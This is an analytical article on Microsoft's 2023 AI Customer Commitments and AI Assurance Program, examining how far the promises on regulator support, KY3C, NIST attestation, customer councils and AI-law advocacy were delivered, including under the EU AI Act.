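# Microsoft's AI Customer Commitments and AI Assurance Program

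## The June 2023 announcement and the policy paper behind it

Microsoft's AI Customer Commitments are three promises that the company made on 8 June 2023 to the businesses and public bodies that use its AI services. One was to create an AI Assurance Program to help customers ensure that the AI applications they run on Microsoft's platforms meet legal and regulatory requirements. The others were to share its own methods for "responsible AI", the industry's phrase for building and using AI safely, fairly and lawfully, and to provide customers with advisers and partner firms as they wrote their own rules. Two weeks earlier, Microsoft had published a policy paper, *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (2023), known as the Blueprint. Several ideas in the promises come from this paper.

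Antony Cook, a corporate vice president and deputy general counsel, made the announcement on Microsoft's official blog. According to his profile in Microsoft's *Governing AI*, a later British edition of the policy paper, Cook leads more than 350 legal and government affairs staff in over 50 countries. Their main job is legal support for Microsoft's sales organisation.

In the blog post Microsoft (2023) broke each promise into parts:

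1. Share what Microsoft learns about responsible AI. The company would publish internal documents, pass on parts of its staff training, and place experts around the world to answer customers' questions. The documents include the Responsible AI Standard (Microsoft's rules for designing, building and testing AI systems), a template and guide for assessing an AI system's impact, and Transparency Notes, which tell customers what an AI service can do and where its limits lie.
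2. Create the AI Assurance Program. It would have four parts: help in dealing with regulators; a statement of how Microsoft implements the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); customer councils, in which customers tell Microsoft what they need; and "regulatory advocacy", meaning Microsoft's own efforts to shape AI law.
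3. Support customers as they set up their own AI governance. Microsoft would form a team of legal and regulatory experts for this, and start a program with partner firms, beginning with the accounting and consulting firms PwC and EY.

In the blog post, Cook supported the offer by saying that Microsoft had nearly 350 engineers, lawyers and policy experts "dedicated" to governing AI. The Blueprint gives the same figure but adds that somewhat more than a third of them, so perhaps 120 people, worked on responsible AI full-time.

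### Why Microsoft made the promises

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and its more capable GPT-4 model in March 2023. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and investor, sold access to these models through its Azure OpenAI Service. Customers build applications that send text to a model running in Microsoft's data centres and receive its answer. The day before Cook's post, Microsoft opened a version of the service to US government agencies. VentureBeat treated the two announcements as one effort to assure business customers that they could trust Microsoft's AI.

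Those customers had reason to hesitate, because governments were still working out which existing laws covered AI and what new ones to write. The White House had just called in the leading AI companies to ask for safety commitments. Existing laws applied in the meantime. Microsoft's Blueprint gives the example of a bank, which may not discriminate by race or gender when it approves mortgages. If the bank uses AI in its lending decisions, it still has that duty and can't defend itself in court by saying that a machine made the choice. CIO Dive noted that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had given businesses a similar warning.

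Another concern was the exposure of confidential information. In May 2023, Samsung banned direct use of ChatGPT after press reports that some employees had entered proprietary code into it. Kurt Mackie mentioned the case in his Redmond Magazine article *Microsoft Floats AI Customer Commitments*.

Such worries often go to a company's lawyers, who can delay a purchase. CIO Dive cited a survey of 1,700 software buyers by the review site G2, in which more than a third of respondents from large North American companies said their legal teams carry out the security and privacy checks on new software. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, the share was more than half. A supplier therefore gains a good deal if its own lawyers can reassure the customer's lawyers. This commercial motive doesn't make Microsoft's promises insincere, but it helps explain why the AI Assurance Program covers only applications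 that customers deploy on Microsoft's platforms.

### What came from the Blueprint

Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, wrote the Blueprint's foreword. Half of the paper describes how Microsoft governs AI internally. The other half is advice to governments, in five points:

1. Governments should build on existing safety frameworks, above all NIST's, for instance by requiring suppliers of critical AI systems to the US government to attest that they follow it.
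2. AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, should have "safety brakes" that let people slow them down or stop them.
3. The law should follow the layers of the technology, with existing law governing applications, and new licences for the most capable models and the data centres that run them.
4. Companies should be more open about their AI systems, and academics and nonprofit organisations should get access to computing power and models.
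5. Governments and companies should work together to use AI against the social problems that new technology brings, such as deepfakes.

The Blueprint is mostly a program for legislators, but one of its sentences reappears almost word for word in Cook's announcement of the customer commitments. In both, Microsoft wrote that an organisation that creates or uses AI will have to "develop and implement its own governance systems". The Blueprint applied this only to organisations with "advanced" AI systems. Cook dropped the adjective, so the announcement's version covers every Microsoft customer that creates or uses AI.

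The promise also has a direct precursor in the Blueprint's discussion of the applications layer (the programs through which people use an AI model). Microsoft argued there that a model's effects on particular people depend on the application as well as the model, and that often nobody can test for those effects until the application exists. It concluded that the company that supplies the model and the company that puts it to use must share responsibility, and that a large supplier should help the second company acquire the skills it needs but may not have. Microsoft said it had done such work for two decades on matters like privacy and cybersecurity, and for five years on AI, and that it would now work "more broadly and deeply with our customers in the year ahead". Cook's announcement followed fourteen days later.

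The argument is reasonable, because nobody can tell whether a general language model will discriminate in mortgage lending without knowing what the bank asks of it and what the bank does with the answer. It also suits Microsoft, because it leaves the customer answerable for the application. But in the same paper Microsoft proposed licences for developers of highly capable models and operators of AI data centres, which would have placed obligations on Microsoft itself.

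Cook took two more pieces from the Blueprint. The first is KY3C, short for know your cloud, your customers and your content, which extends to AI the rule that banks must know who their customers are. The second is the NIST framework, which Microsoft had already told the White House it would implement. Under regulatory advocacy, Cook listed the Blueprint itself and a presentation of it by Smith. These are odd items in a package of help for customers, because the paper was already public and Microsoft would presumably have kept making its case to governments without an AI Assurance Program. Still, a bank or a hospital may well benefit if countries adopt compatible AI rules, which Microsoft said it would argue for.

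### What the announcement left open

In the June 2023 post, Cook did not specify who qualified for the AI Assurance Program, what it would cost, or when it would start. He set no deadline or measure of success for any of the promises, and offered no remedy if Microsoft failed to keep one. Microsoft later wrote in the British edition of its paper that the program was open to customers around the world, but gave no other eligibility criteria. It still described the program as something it was "creating" and left the NIST statement out of the list of the program's parts.

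The wording of the central promise is careful. Microsoft would "help you ensure" that applications meet the legal requirements. Accountants use the word "assurance" for an independent examiner's opinion on somebody else's claims, and a reader could easily expect something of that sort from a program with this name. Cook described nothing like it. No one at Microsoft would examine a customer's application and certify it, and Microsoft did not guarantee that a customer who took the help would be within the law. If the bank's lending system turned out to discriminate, the bank would still have to answer for it, and the post contains no offer to share the penalty. (The copyright promise of September 2023 is different in just this respect, since Microsoft undertook there to defend customers in court and pay what they lost, on stated conditions.)

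The announcement was a blog post, not a contract, and Microsoft couldn't give all the terms of a program that didn't exist yet. Some of the wording is still firm enough to check, such as the statements that Microsoft "will attest" to its use of the NIST framework and "will create" a team of experts. On KY3C, Cook wrote only that Microsoft would "want to work with you", which commits it to very little.

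### How the press took it

On the day of the announcement, Mackie wrote in Redmond Magazine that the commitments "appear to be general statements of principle" and that Microsoft was still creating the AI Assurance Program and had not described its exact details. A second version of the article, Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Outlines AI Commitments to Customers* (2023), repeats the remark about the missing details but omits the line about principles. Both versions mention that Microsoft had recently cut its Ethics and Society team, which had worked with the company's software developers on AI.

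Muskaan Saxena was harsher in TechRadar's *Microsoft doesn't want us to be scared of AI*, under the subheading "Too little too late". Saxena complained partly that Microsoft had released the technology before discussing how to look after its users. Saxena also described the loss of the ethics team in nearly the same words as Mackie, and wrote that it did not inspire confidence that Microsoft would keep its new promises.

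The criticism about missing details is correct, as anyone can confirm by reading the post. The one about the ethics team is weaker. Cutting a team that advised Microsoft's own developers is some evidence of the company's priorities, but little evidence of whether it would send lawyers to help a customer, and the Blueprint says Microsoft plans to increase its responsible AI staff in the next financial year. Mackie also mentioned such hiring plans, but found them hard to reconcile with the cut. VentureBeat and CIO Dive mostly restated the announcement, and none of these articles quotes a customer or a regulator on whether the promises would be useful.

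Cook's June post ends by conceding that the commitments were "only the start" and that Microsoft would have to build on them as technology and regulation changed. In the autumn 2023 issue of the trade magazine Technology Record, Cook said the work was "still in the early days" and the response so far had been "positive". The interview includes no figures for how many customers had taken part, and it describes the AI Assurance Program much as the June post did, largely in the future tense.

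### Where the later evidence comes from

Most of what the public knows about delivery of the commitments comes from Microsoft's annual reports on its own AI governance. Microsoft promised such a report in the Blueprint, to cover its "policies, systems, progress, and performance" in managing AI, and has kept the promise with reports in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The foreword to the first report dates the promise to July 2023, two months too late. In *Providing further transparency on our responsible AI efforts*, Smith and Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote that one purpose of the reporting was to "hold ourselves accountable".

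The reports are useful, but Microsoft decides what goes into them, and what it counts changes from year to year. Microsoft devoted a page of the first report, from May 2024, to the customer commitments. It said it had created the AI Assurance Program and was still meeting customer councils, and that 11 firms had joined its partner program. The number of partners is the only figure on the page that helps show whether Microsoft kept its commitments. The page does not include the number of customers that had used the AI Assurance Program or the names of the regulators it had helped them deal with.

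A year later, Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* used a different measure, "hundreds of meetings and events" with customers since the launch, which could include anything from a day's work with a bank's compliance team to a conference talk. The passage on the commitments no longer names the AI Assurance Program. It also wrongly describes the commitments as "starting with" the copyright promise, which Microsoft made three months after Cook's post. The error is small, but it matters because outsiders must rely on the report for the company's account of its own history.

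Outsiders can check the reports' claims that Microsoft published a document or signed up a named partner. For claims about meetings, councils and help with regulators, they have only the company's word, and there is no count of customers who asked for help and did not get it. Microsoft's AI governance has had some outside checking. In a blog post on the third report, Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the company cites its certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. But that certification covers Microsoft's own processes and products, not what it did for customers under the 2023 promises.

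The table of contents in Microsoft's third *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) has no entry for the AI Customer Commitments. The report now covers help for customers under the heading "Equipping developers and customers". Microsoft may have folded the commitments into its ordinary customer support, or it may only have rearranged the report.

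## Help with regulators and legal compliance

The first element of the AI Assurance Program is regulator engagement support. Microsoft offered to help customers in regulated industries, such as banks, insurers and hospitals, work with their regulators when they adopt AI. In the Technology Record interview, Cook said the offer built on several years of work with banks and their regulators to help the banks move to the cloud within the rules. Microsoft now planned to "expand our assistance offerings" to rules on AI.

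### What Microsoft already did for banks

A bank that moves its records to Microsoft's data centres is still responsible for them, and its supervisor will want to be able to inspect those data centres. In the United States, the Bank Service Company Act allows bank regulators to examine outside firms that do a bank's work. Microsoft writes in *Critical digital infrastructure for financial services* that for "nearly a decade" its contracts have given regulators a right of examination and customers similar audit rights.

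Microsoft (2021) set out these rights in a contract amendment for financial firms in Germany. A supervisor who asks for an examination gets unrestricted access to the premises, systems, data and staff behind the service, and Microsoft and the firm each bear their own costs. The firm may also send in its own auditors, but it then pays $4,000 a day for each Microsoft employee who helps them, plus travel. If the supervisor publishes new guidance that affects the service, the firm can ask Microsoft for a written account of how far the service meets it, and can ask for changes to the service. If the two sides can't agree, the firm may leave without penalty, though Microsoft keeps any prepaid fees.

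A bank can enforce these rights. The rest of the help consists of documents and access to people. *Compliance Program now publicly available for financial services customers* announced a program that Microsoft opened in 2015 for financial firms that used Office 365. Dervish Tayyip, then an assistant general counsel at Microsoft, said these firms got webcasts about audits, summaries of penetration tests (staged break-ins that look for weaknesses), and access to Microsoft's specialists and external auditors. *Supporting modern technology policy for the financial services industry* describes a checklist that Microsoft drew up when the European Banking Authority issued guidelines for banks that use the cloud. The checklist matches Microsoft's contract terms to each requirement.

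The compliance program is now open to customers in every industry, for a fee. The program's page lists one-to-one sessions with Microsoft experts, help with a fixed number of risk questionnaires, and events where members hear from regulators and each other. Microsoft also warns there that it "will not provide legal advice or representations of your compliance". Customers can use their right of audit without joining the program.

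Banks with questions about AI seem to end up in this paid program. Microsoft's *How responsible AI helps financial services manage risk and assure compliance* refers readers who want to talk to an expert to the compliance program. It never mentions the AI Assurance Program, which may offer free help of its own.

According to the same article, Microsoft contributed to the Monetary Authority of Singapore's AI principles in 2018, and it reports similar exchanges with the Bank of England, the Dutch central bank, the French banking supervisor and others. These discussions were about what the rules should be. The article gives no example of Microsoft helping a particular bank answer its supervisor's questions about a particular AI system.

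The cloud precedent shows that Microsoft can satisfy demanding supervisors when it has a commercial reason to, which could reasonably reassure a bank's lawyer. But the cloud posed an easier problem. The 2021 amendment lets a bank's auditors check that Microsoft keeps to its contract terms, meets its promised service levels, protects the bank's data and runs a secure service. Microsoft can prepare most of the evidence once and reuse it for thousands of customers. With AI, a supervisor will also ask whether the model's answers lead the bank to treat people unlawfully. That depends on what each bank does with the answers, and none of the amendment's four audit subjects covers it. The amendment also applies only to what Microsoft calls Core Online Services, which it lists in a separate document, so a bank would have to check that its AI service is on the list.

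### From KYC to KY3C

Cook also borrowed the "know your customer" (KYC) rule from finance. Banks must verify who their customers are, judge how risky each one is, and monitor their transactions for signs of money laundering or terrorist financing. In the Blueprint, Microsoft turned this rule into three duties, called KY3C, which concern the cloud, the customer and the content.

Under Microsoft's plan, the developer of a powerful AI model would have to know the cloud, meaning which data centres the model runs in. These data centres would have a government licence.

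The duty to know the customer falls to whichever company deals with the customer directly, which could be the model's developer, an application supplier or the cloud operator. That company would have to know who is using the model, at least for sensitive purposes. In a later passage, Microsoft gives this duty to the cloud operator alone and concedes that "more thought and discussion" is needed about who should collect and keep the customer data. It also suggests that cloud operators might report to a regulator any customer who uses enough computing power to train a large model, much as banks report suspicious payments.

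The duty to know the content is meant to benefit the public. A label or other mark would show people when AI has produced content such as a video or audio recording, or has altered certain kinds of original material.

Almost all of this needs a legislature to create the licences, the regulator who receives the reports and the law on labels. Much of the scheme also concerns only the most powerful models, and a hospital that rents a model from Microsoft neither develops such models nor runs data centres for them. Yet in the June 2023 announcement, Cook offered to apply KY3C with ordinary customers, in a passage that Windows Central's *Microsoft outlines its 'AI Customer Commitments' to keep artificial intelligence in check* reproduces. He called KY3C an approach that "creates certain obligations", but he didn't say who would have them or towards whom, and an approach can't oblige anyone without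 a law or contract behind it.

A charitable reading is that Microsoft would help customers adopt the habits behind the rule and record where a model runs, who may use it and where its output goes. That would be useful, but it is fairly ordinary record-keeping that a well-run bank already does for its other software.

Few later sources mention KY3C. By the autumn, Cook was using firmer wording, telling Technology Record that Microsoft "will collaborate with customers to apply KY3C". In the June post, Microsoft had said only that it wanted to do so. Cook still gave no method. In a list of voluntary commitments from July 2023, Microsoft (2023) promised to support the development of an expanded know-your-customer concept, directly after a promise to support a licensing regime for powerful models. In that list, the concept is again a proposal for lawmakers. Neither the interview nor the list names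 a customer that had tried KY3C.

### An illustration: a bank that assesses loans

Microsoft hasn't shown how KY3C would work for a customer, so the table applies each part of it to an invented bank. The bank rents a language model that Microsoft hosts. The model reads each loan application, summarises it, and recommends approval or refusal to a loan officer, who makes the decision.

| Part of KY3C | What it would ask | What Microsoft could supply | What stays with the bank |
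|---|---|---|---|
| Know your cloud | Which data centres run the model, and are they secure? | Data locations, audit reports, summaries of penetration tests | Choosing a service that its supervisor will accept, and checking it over time |
| Know your customer | Who uses the model, and for what sensitive purpose? | Its own check on the bank, and controls on who can log in | Deciding which staff may use the tool, and the usual KYC checks on borrowers |
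| Know your content | Can the public tell when AI made something? | Marks in the images and video that its tools generate | Telling applicants, where the law requires it, that they are dealing with AI |

Some of this help is useful. The content row matters least for a bank that refuses loans by letter, because the Blueprint's labels are mainly for media such as video and audio.

Suppose the bank has done everything in the table, and the tool recommends approval for 60% of men and 45% of women with the same incomes and debts. Nothing in KY3C would reveal this disparity, because its three parts cover where a model runs, who uses it and whether people can recognise its output. The bank's most serious legal risk lies in what the model recommends. KYC came from the fight against money laundering, where the danger is a dishonest customer, but a lending system can be unlawful even when the customer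 is honest.

As Microsoft acknowledged in the Blueprint, the law against discrimination in lending still applies when a bank uses AI, so the bank has to test the tool. Microsoft can help with this. It writes in its article on financial services that it gives Azure OpenAI customers the tools it uses itself to evaluate the quality of language models. It also offers ways to track which version of a model the bank was using at a given time. But only the bank has the applications, loan officers' decisions and repayment records needed to test whether its use of the tool is discriminatory.

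Explaining why a loan was refused is harder still, and American lenders must give rejected applicants the reasons. Microsoft claims in the same article that its Azure OpenAI Service lets evaluators "explain why a model makes the predictions it does". That description is generous. A version history can show which model produced a recommendation, but not why. On its *AI Act* page, the European Commission justifies the new rules partly on the grounds that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision. A bank would be unwise to rely on Microsoft's claim when dealing with its supervisor.

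Microsoft's June 2023 offer of help still left the bank responsible for a tool that discriminates. Microsoft is more direct in the documentation for its financial services cloud, where it tells customers they are "wholly responsible" for ensuring their own compliance with the law.

### The promise under the EU AI Act

When Cook offered help with AI rules in 2023, governments had not yet written most of them. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is a good test of the offer because it is detailed and covers the hypothetical bank. The European Commission lists credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan among the "high-risk" uses, which carry the heaviest duties of any the Act allows.

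The Act divides those duties mainly between providers, who put an AI system on the market or into service, and deployers, who use one in their work. A provider of a high-risk system must, among other things, run a quality management system and have the AI system assessed against the Act's requirements before release. A deployer has lighter duties, which under the 2024 text include following the provider's instructions and assigning competent people to oversee the system.

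A customer can easily get its own role wrong. According to the summary in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), deployers take on a provider's obligations if they put their own brand on somebody else's system, modify it substantially or turn it to a high-risk use. A bank that turns a general language model into a credit-scoring system therefore probably becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with Microsoft as its supplier. If it buys a finished credit-scoring product instead, it is more likely to remain a deployer. A bank would want to settle this with an expert before it builds anything, and since Microsoft gives no legal advice, the expert would have to come from elsewhere.

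Microsoft does have duties towards such a bank. In Microsoft's January 2025 post *Innovating in line with the European Union's AI Act*, Crampton wrote that a company in Microsoft's position "must support" business customers who build its tools into a high-risk system. Crampton linked this to the AI Customer Commitments, but dated them to June 2024, a year late. The connection is fair, but it changes the value of the commitments in Europe, because the law will require Microsoft and its competitors to provide, for high-risk systems, part of what Microsoft offered voluntarily in 2023.

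Microsoft publishes less on the EU AI Act than one might expect. Its Trust Center, the part of its website about security and compliance, has a page called *Innovate with AI while complying with the EU AI Act*. The page offers an overview of the law, papers on Microsoft's approach and on banned practices, and a starter guide to AI literacy. It also answers one common question about what the Act is and three that are mostly about how Microsoft itself complies, for instance by changing its contracts to prevent improper use of its systems. The invented bank would learn much more about Microsoft's compliance than about its own duties.

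Such material also goes out of date quickly. Microsoft's (2025) literacy overview for customers quotes the Act's original Article 4, which required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended this to a weaker duty to take measures that support the development of AI literacy. A customer who still works from the older document will do more than the law now requires.

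The same law moved the dates that matter most to a lender. High-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, as the law firm Cuatrecasas recalls in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendment took effect on 27 July, less than a week before that deadline. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, the dates now in force are:

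- 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists in its Annex III, including access to essential services such as credit;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The standards matter to a bank because a system that follows them counts as complying with the matching parts of the Act. According to the European Parliament briefing, only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

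The amendment changes who may use sensitive personal data to test for discrimination. To find out whether a lending tool disadvantages an ethnic group, a bank needs to know which applicants belong to that group, and European privacy law treats ethnicity as especially sensitive data. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and with strict safeguards. The amendment extended this permission to deployers, so the bank can rely on it whether it counts as a provider or a deployer.

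The EU now legally requires something close to "know your content". Providers of systems that generate content must mark the output, and since 2 December 2026 this has also applied to certain systems that were on the market before August. Microsoft's Trust Center page says the company is putting the required disclosures in place and wants to make clear to customers which of the outside models it sells offer them. This gives customers something more definite than Cook offered on KY3C in 2023. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply for another year, so no European bank can yet say how much Microsoft's support will help when a supervisor enforces them.

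## The NIST attestation, customer councils and lobbying on AI law

The AI Assurance Program's other elements were an attestation on the NIST framework, customer councils and regulatory advocacy. The attestation should be the easiest to check, because it would presumably be a document.

### The NIST framework

Congress called for the framework in a 2020 law. NIST published it in January 2023, after a year and a half of work with government agencies, civil society groups and technology companies, including Microsoft. In comments on a draft, Microsoft asked NIST to recommend impact assessments and offered its own template as an example. Microsoft had tried to shape the guidance it later promised to follow, so it's unsurprising that its internal rules were already close to the framework.

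The framework divides the handling of AI risk into four functions. The invented bank, with its tool for assessing loan applications, can illustrate them:

- Govern: decide who is responsible and what the rules are. The bank names a manager who must approve the tool before anyone uses it.
- Map: work out what could go wrong, and for whom. The tool might favour men over women with the same finances, or invent a debt when it summarises an application.
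- Measure: test how often these things happen. The bank runs several thousand old applications through the tool, compares the recommendations for men and women, and counts the invented facts.
- Manage: act on the results. The bank corrects the tool or abandons it, and keeps watching it if it stays in use.

Microsoft sorts its own practices in the same way. Its May 2024 report lists expert review of high-impact uses under "govern" and red teaming, in which staff try to make a system misbehave, under "map". Its measurements include "groundedness", or how well an answer matches the documents it draws on. To manage risks, Microsoft filters harmful content and releases a product to a small group of users first.

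### What Microsoft promised to attest

In self-attestation, an organisation formally states that something about itself is true, and nobody outside checks it. In an audit or certification, an independent examiner looks at the evidence and can refuse approval. Self-attestation is cheaper and quicker, and it has some value because customers can hold a company to a specific written claim. Its value depends on how specific the claim is and what happens if it's false.

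In the Blueprint, Microsoft proposed a fairly demanding attestation requirement for suppliers to the US government. It would apply to "critical decision systems", meaning AI that can significantly affect people's rights, opportunities or access to important services. Federal agencies would buy such AI only from suppliers that had attested to a minimum level of implementation of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which a new NIST office could set.

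The promise to customers has no minimum level and no deadline. In the June 2023 post, Microsoft promised to attest to "how" it was implementing the framework, which sounds more like a description than a declaration that it had passed a test. A bank's risk staff could learn more from a detailed description than from a one-line declaration.

Microsoft did say in its pledge to the White House that it would work on the implementation itself over the summer of 2023, so that all its AI services would benefit. A customer who read both documents could reasonably have expected the attestation that autumn or soon after.

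### What followed

The closest thing to a public attestation is a February 2024 letter to NIST, in which Microsoft (2024) listed 18 of its practices under the four functions. The table compares the letter's wording with that of Microsoft's other documents.

| Date | Document | What Microsoft wrote about the framework |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Blueprint | "we will implement" it |
| June 2023 | Customer commitments | "We will attest to how we are implementing" it |
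| February 2024 | Letter to NIST | Microsoft has "committed to implementing" it |
| May 2024 | First transparency report | The program includes "our promise to attest" |
| 2026 | Third transparency report | "we align this work with" its functions |

Eleven months after the announcement, Microsoft had still only promised the attestation. It doesn't appear to have published anything since then that it calls an attestation to the NIST framework, though it may have given one to customers privately. Microsoft keeps audit reports and white papers on its Service Trust Portal, a website where some documents are available only to people who log in and accept a non-disclosure agreement. An attestation restricted in this way could still help a customer's lawyers, but the public couldn't check it.

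Some of the letter's 18 entries would be useful to a customer. For example, Microsoft explains that it restricts who may use higher-risk capabilities such as facial recognition, and for what purposes. But the list is mainly about generative AI, whereas the White House pledge covered all of Microsoft's AI services. Most entries also describe a policy without giving any evidence of how well it works.

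Microsoft acknowledged in the letter that, for the "measure" function, the field lacks widely recognised scientific methods for proving that a test measures what it is meant to measure. Tests are also hard to reuse, since questions that suit a system for summarising sales figures make no sense for one that summarises email. This limits what a customer could learn from any attestation, because Microsoft could truthfully attest that it measures a risk when nobody knows how good the measurement is.

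Microsoft also announced a white paper about its Copilot assistant that month. *How Microsoft 365 Delivers Trustworthy AI Blog Post*, D365Hub's repost of the announcement, lists a section on the NIST framework in the part of the paper about how Microsoft "plans to address" various regulations and frameworks. This section may come closer to what Cook promised, though the announcement doesn't present it as an attestation.

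The word "align" in the 2026 report doesn't show whether Microsoft finished the implementation, because the company had already called its Responsible AI Standard "closely aligned" with the framework in the Blueprint, before the summer's work began. But the 2026 report also gives figures that suggest a working system, with nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026 and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses. Microsoft seems to have done much of the work without publishing the formal statement.

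### Outside certification

For some products, Microsoft has obtained certification under ISO 42001, which is stronger than a self-attestation. The standard covers an organisation's "AI management system", meaning the policies, objectives and processes with which it develops or uses AI. *How Microsoft 365 Copilot builds customer trust with responsible AI*, a 2025 post by Microsoft general manager Oliver Bell, describes it as the first AI risk standard to offer outside certification. The standard had not yet been published in June 2023, so Microsoft could hardly have offered customers a certificate instead of an attestation then.

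Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Excel and other office programs, got its certificate in March 2025. At the 2026 recertification, the auditor found no breaches of the standard and suggested no improvements, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test*. Microsoft's post on the 2026 report says the certification by then also covered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot and Foundry, the platform on which customers build their own AI applications. Of these products, Foundry is the most relevant to a bank building a lending tool.

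EY tested Copilot against the standard beforehand. EY's *How Microsoft 365 Copilot builds customer trust with responsible AI* describes the firm as a long-time adviser to Microsoft, and EY was also one of the two launch partners for the customer commitments. Its praise for Copilot is therefore weak evidence. The certification is better evidence because it rests on a separate outside auditor's work.

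Even so, a certified management system doesn't guarantee that an AI system's answers are fair. An auditor can confirm that Microsoft has a process for finding and reducing bias without seeing the bank's lending tool. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* says that customers who want their own certification may use Copilot's certificate as part of their case, but must hire an assessor to examine their organisation and how they have set up Copilot.

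Microsoft has also published a self-assessment against a different set of rules. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, runs a public registry of suppliers' answers to questionnaires about their security and AI controls. Vaiti (2025), in *Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001*, announced that Microsoft had submitted its answers for Microsoft 365 and that the alliance had checked them for completeness and clarity. Vaiti also described a document that explains how Copilot meets each control in ISO 42001.

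A NIST attestation could have taken the same form, so Microsoft clearly knows how to write one. Many customers would probably prefer the ISO certificate, since an outsider checked it, but the certificate doesn't fulfil the original promise. The certificates cover particular products, and a customer that uses another Microsoft AI service still lacks the statement Cook offered.

### The customer councils

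Cook wanted the councils' views on how Microsoft could supply "the most relevant and compliant AI technology and tools". In the May 2024 report, Microsoft repeated the phrase and said it was still engaging with councils, so some presumably existed by then. Microsoft didn't say who sat on them, how many there were, how often they met or whether it changed anything as a result.

Some of this silence may be justified. A hospital may not want competitors or patients to know which AI tools it is considering, and people speak more freely in private. But Microsoft could protect council members and still publish the number of meetings or a summary of the main requests.

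Microsoft did something like this for news publishers in the same report. Publishers told the company that they were hesitant to let it train AI on their articles, but feared that opting out would affect how their work appeared in search results. Microsoft responded with controls that let them decide more precisely how it uses their content. The report shows who complained, what they wanted and what they got, but nothing comparable is public about the customer councils.

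There is also no visible link between the councils and the biggest recent change to Microsoft's internal rules, the version of the Responsible AI Standard described in the 2026 report. Microsoft says it consulted more than 80 employees from over 30 teams on that version. It doesn't mention customers in that passage, although it says that societal expectations and new regulation will inform later updates. Customers may have influenced the Standard indirectly, through the sales staff and engineers who deal with them. Without any record of their work, the councils are hard to distinguish from the product research that any large software company does.

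### The law Microsoft asked for

Microsoft promised customers that it would promote "effective and interoperable" AI regulation, with rules that are compatible across countries. The Blueprint describes in some detail how its plan would work, with existing law for applications and licences for the most capable models.

Microsoft wanted governments to give their agencies more AI experts so that they could enforce existing law. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, would need people who could judge a company's use of AI in clinical trials. Microsoft also wanted a new agency to grant or refuse the licences. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked Congress for a licensing scheme the week before.

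A developer would have to notify the agency before a large training run, look for dangerous capabilities, and let its own experts and outsiders test the model before release. It could then run the model only in a licensed data centre. To get that licence, the data centre's operator would have to meet cybersecurity, physical security and safety requirements, and might also have to show that it complied with export controls.

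Deciding which models need a licence is the hard part. Microsoft suggested that governments might start with the amount of computing power used in training, which is fairly easy to measure, and soon move to a test of what a model can do. It acknowledged that computing power was an imperfect guide and would probably become a worse one, since better algorithms let developers build capable models with less of it.

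### Do customers want the same law?

Customers mostly share Microsoft's interest in consistent AI laws across countries. A bank that operates in ten countries would rather build one set of controls than ten. In the 2026 report, Microsoft says it analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws while rewriting its Standard, an analysis few customers could afford. A regional hospital has little chance of persuading a foreign legislature to adopt compatible rules, and it pays nothing for Microsoft's lobbying.

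Their interests are more likely to differ over who should bear the duties. The bank might prefer a law that makes the supplier pay when a flaw in the model causes the discrimination, and Microsoft has an obvious reason not to lobby for that. Customers can't have shaped the Blueprint through the councils, because Microsoft published it before announcing them.

Licensing could also reduce customers' choice of supplier. Testing, security and paperwork cost much the same however many customers a developer has, so they are a heavier burden for a small firm. Microsoft also offered to help governments decide which models need a licence and what the requirements should be, which would give an established company a say in the rules for its future competitors. A bank that wanted to run a highly capable model on its own servers would need a licensed data centre. If it couldn't get a licence, it would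 have to rent from a company that had one, and Microsoft would very likely be among them.

Microsoft anticipated some of this in the Blueprint. It wrote that licensing should apply only to a small number of very advanced models, not to the rest of the "rich ecosystem". It said developers would be able to choose among several licensed data centres, or build their own and have them licensed. It also said an operator of critical infrastructure, such as a power company, could qualify for a licence without being a cloud provider of Microsoft's size. Microsoft argued for licensing mainly on safety grounds, writing that society shouldn't depend on developers' self-restraint when some of them will be careless or malicious.

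The best of these replies is that licensing would cover only a few models, which in 2023 would have spared nearly every small developer. This reply gets weaker as training becomes more efficient, because smaller firms can then build models that exceed a fixed capability threshold. They would need licences too, unless the agency kept raising the threshold.

The right to build a data centre is of little use to most firms, because few can pay for anything like the supercomputer that Microsoft built for OpenAI. According to the Blueprint, it had more than 10,000 advanced graphics processors. Developers at the frontier need enormous sums with or without licensing, so the objection to licensing is weaker for them than for mid-sized cloud companies and for customers who want to run a powerful model themselves. The safety benefit of licensing might outweigh the difficulties for these two groups,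 but those difficulties are a reason for customers not to assume that Microsoft is lobbying on their behalf.

Microsoft's emphasis has since shifted. In 2025, it said that effective regulation across borders was still being defined. A year later, it expressed concern that "overly broad or prescriptive regulation could slow innovation and adoption", but also that gaps in the law could undermine trust. In the same passage, Microsoft discussed technical standards, common formats for reporting on AI, and shared methods for checking AI systems, but did not mention licences.

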